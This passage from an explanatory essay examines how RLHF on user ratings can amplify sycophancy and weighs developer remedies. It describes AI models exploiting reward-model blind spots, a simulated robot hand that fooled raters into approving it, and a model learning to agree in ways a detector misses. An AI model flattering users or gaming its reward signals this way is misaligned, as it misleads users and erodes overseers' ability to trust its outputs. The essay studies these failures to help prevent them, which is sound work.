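Real training may not settle either. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the standard requirement that the data must not change too sharply in response to the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF generally doesn't meet this requirement, because a small change in the reward model can change the assistant a lot. The shift from a flattering GPT-4o to a less flattering GPT-5, followed by demands for warmth, looks a bit like a swing. But decisions by OpenAI's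 staff seem to have played a large part, and nobody measured how many users were suspicious.

The loop would behave differently if people came to like what they were given. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who choose among a model's outputs. Their choices train the next model, and their tastes drift towards what it produces. An early advantage then becomes permanent. When an image generator was tested with a simulated user who preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of each round's training data came from a fixed set of real photographs, the mix stayed close to even.

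Their proof that the process settles requires much more fixed data than that. Fixed data would have to make up more than 99.7% of the total even for a simulated user far less decisive than the one in the test. But the idea carries over to assistants, where ratings from a stable panel could limit both swings and lock-in.

Users also have to notice a problem before their ratings can correct it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a model can exploit a reward model's blind spots and then produce data that reinforce them when the reward model is retrained. The paper proposes a penalty that accounts for this effect on retraining, and the penalty led to better-aligned answers in a test with a small Llama model. If users notice compliments but miss quiet agreement, repeated rounds of ratings could remove the compliments and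 strengthen the agreement.

### What developers could change, and what it would cost

A developer could count each user equally, however often they rate. In the example, this would raise the flattering answer's share of the vote from 57% back to 60%. The data would then represent users better, and the model would flatter them more. If the suspicious users always voted against flattery, equal counting would raise the share from 43% to 52%, still below the 60% that honest votes would give.

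Developers could also give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. Companies can check paid raters with test questions, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) says this isn't feasible for anonymous users and instead uses performance gaps between models to decide which users' choices to trust. If the better model also happened to be warmer, a user who distrusted warmth might seem unreliable.

When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some inconsistent raters may have no real opinion, but others may be rating against changing expectations, as the virtual dog's trainers did.

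Asking people why they disliked an answer would separate complaints about tone from complaints about advice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) supports the general idea of designing interfaces that change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. However, fewer people will answer a follow-up question than press a button, and a box marked "too flattering" might make users suspicious. The question would also let strategic users steer the model more precisely.

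*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the rater believed. In a well-known case, people gave good ratings to a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball could treat their ratings as approval of grasping. In Lang and Forré's theory, a rating is the sum of the features a person thinks she sees, each multiplied by how much she values it.

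Suppose a user values sound advice at 3 points, sincere praise at 1 and flattery at −2. An answer with sound advice and sincere praise should be worth 4 points to her. But she mistakes the praise for flattery and rates the answer 1, lower than the 3 she would give the advice alone. A standard reward model learns from this that sincere praise is bad, while one that accounted for her mistaken belief could learn that she dislikes flattery.

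But if she takes all praise for flattery, no one can learn from her ratings that she values sincere praise, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but have not tested this. A developer that got the beliefs wrong could also explain away justified complaints.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the hidden context. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wider when raters seem to disagree. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to bypass safety training. Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. If the same method were used against flattery,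 it would probably discourage any praise that users disagree about, including encouragement that some of them need.

Finally, a developer can rely less on ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and derives the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also covers only false beliefs, so it wouldn't help when the model overpraises a mediocre cover letter.
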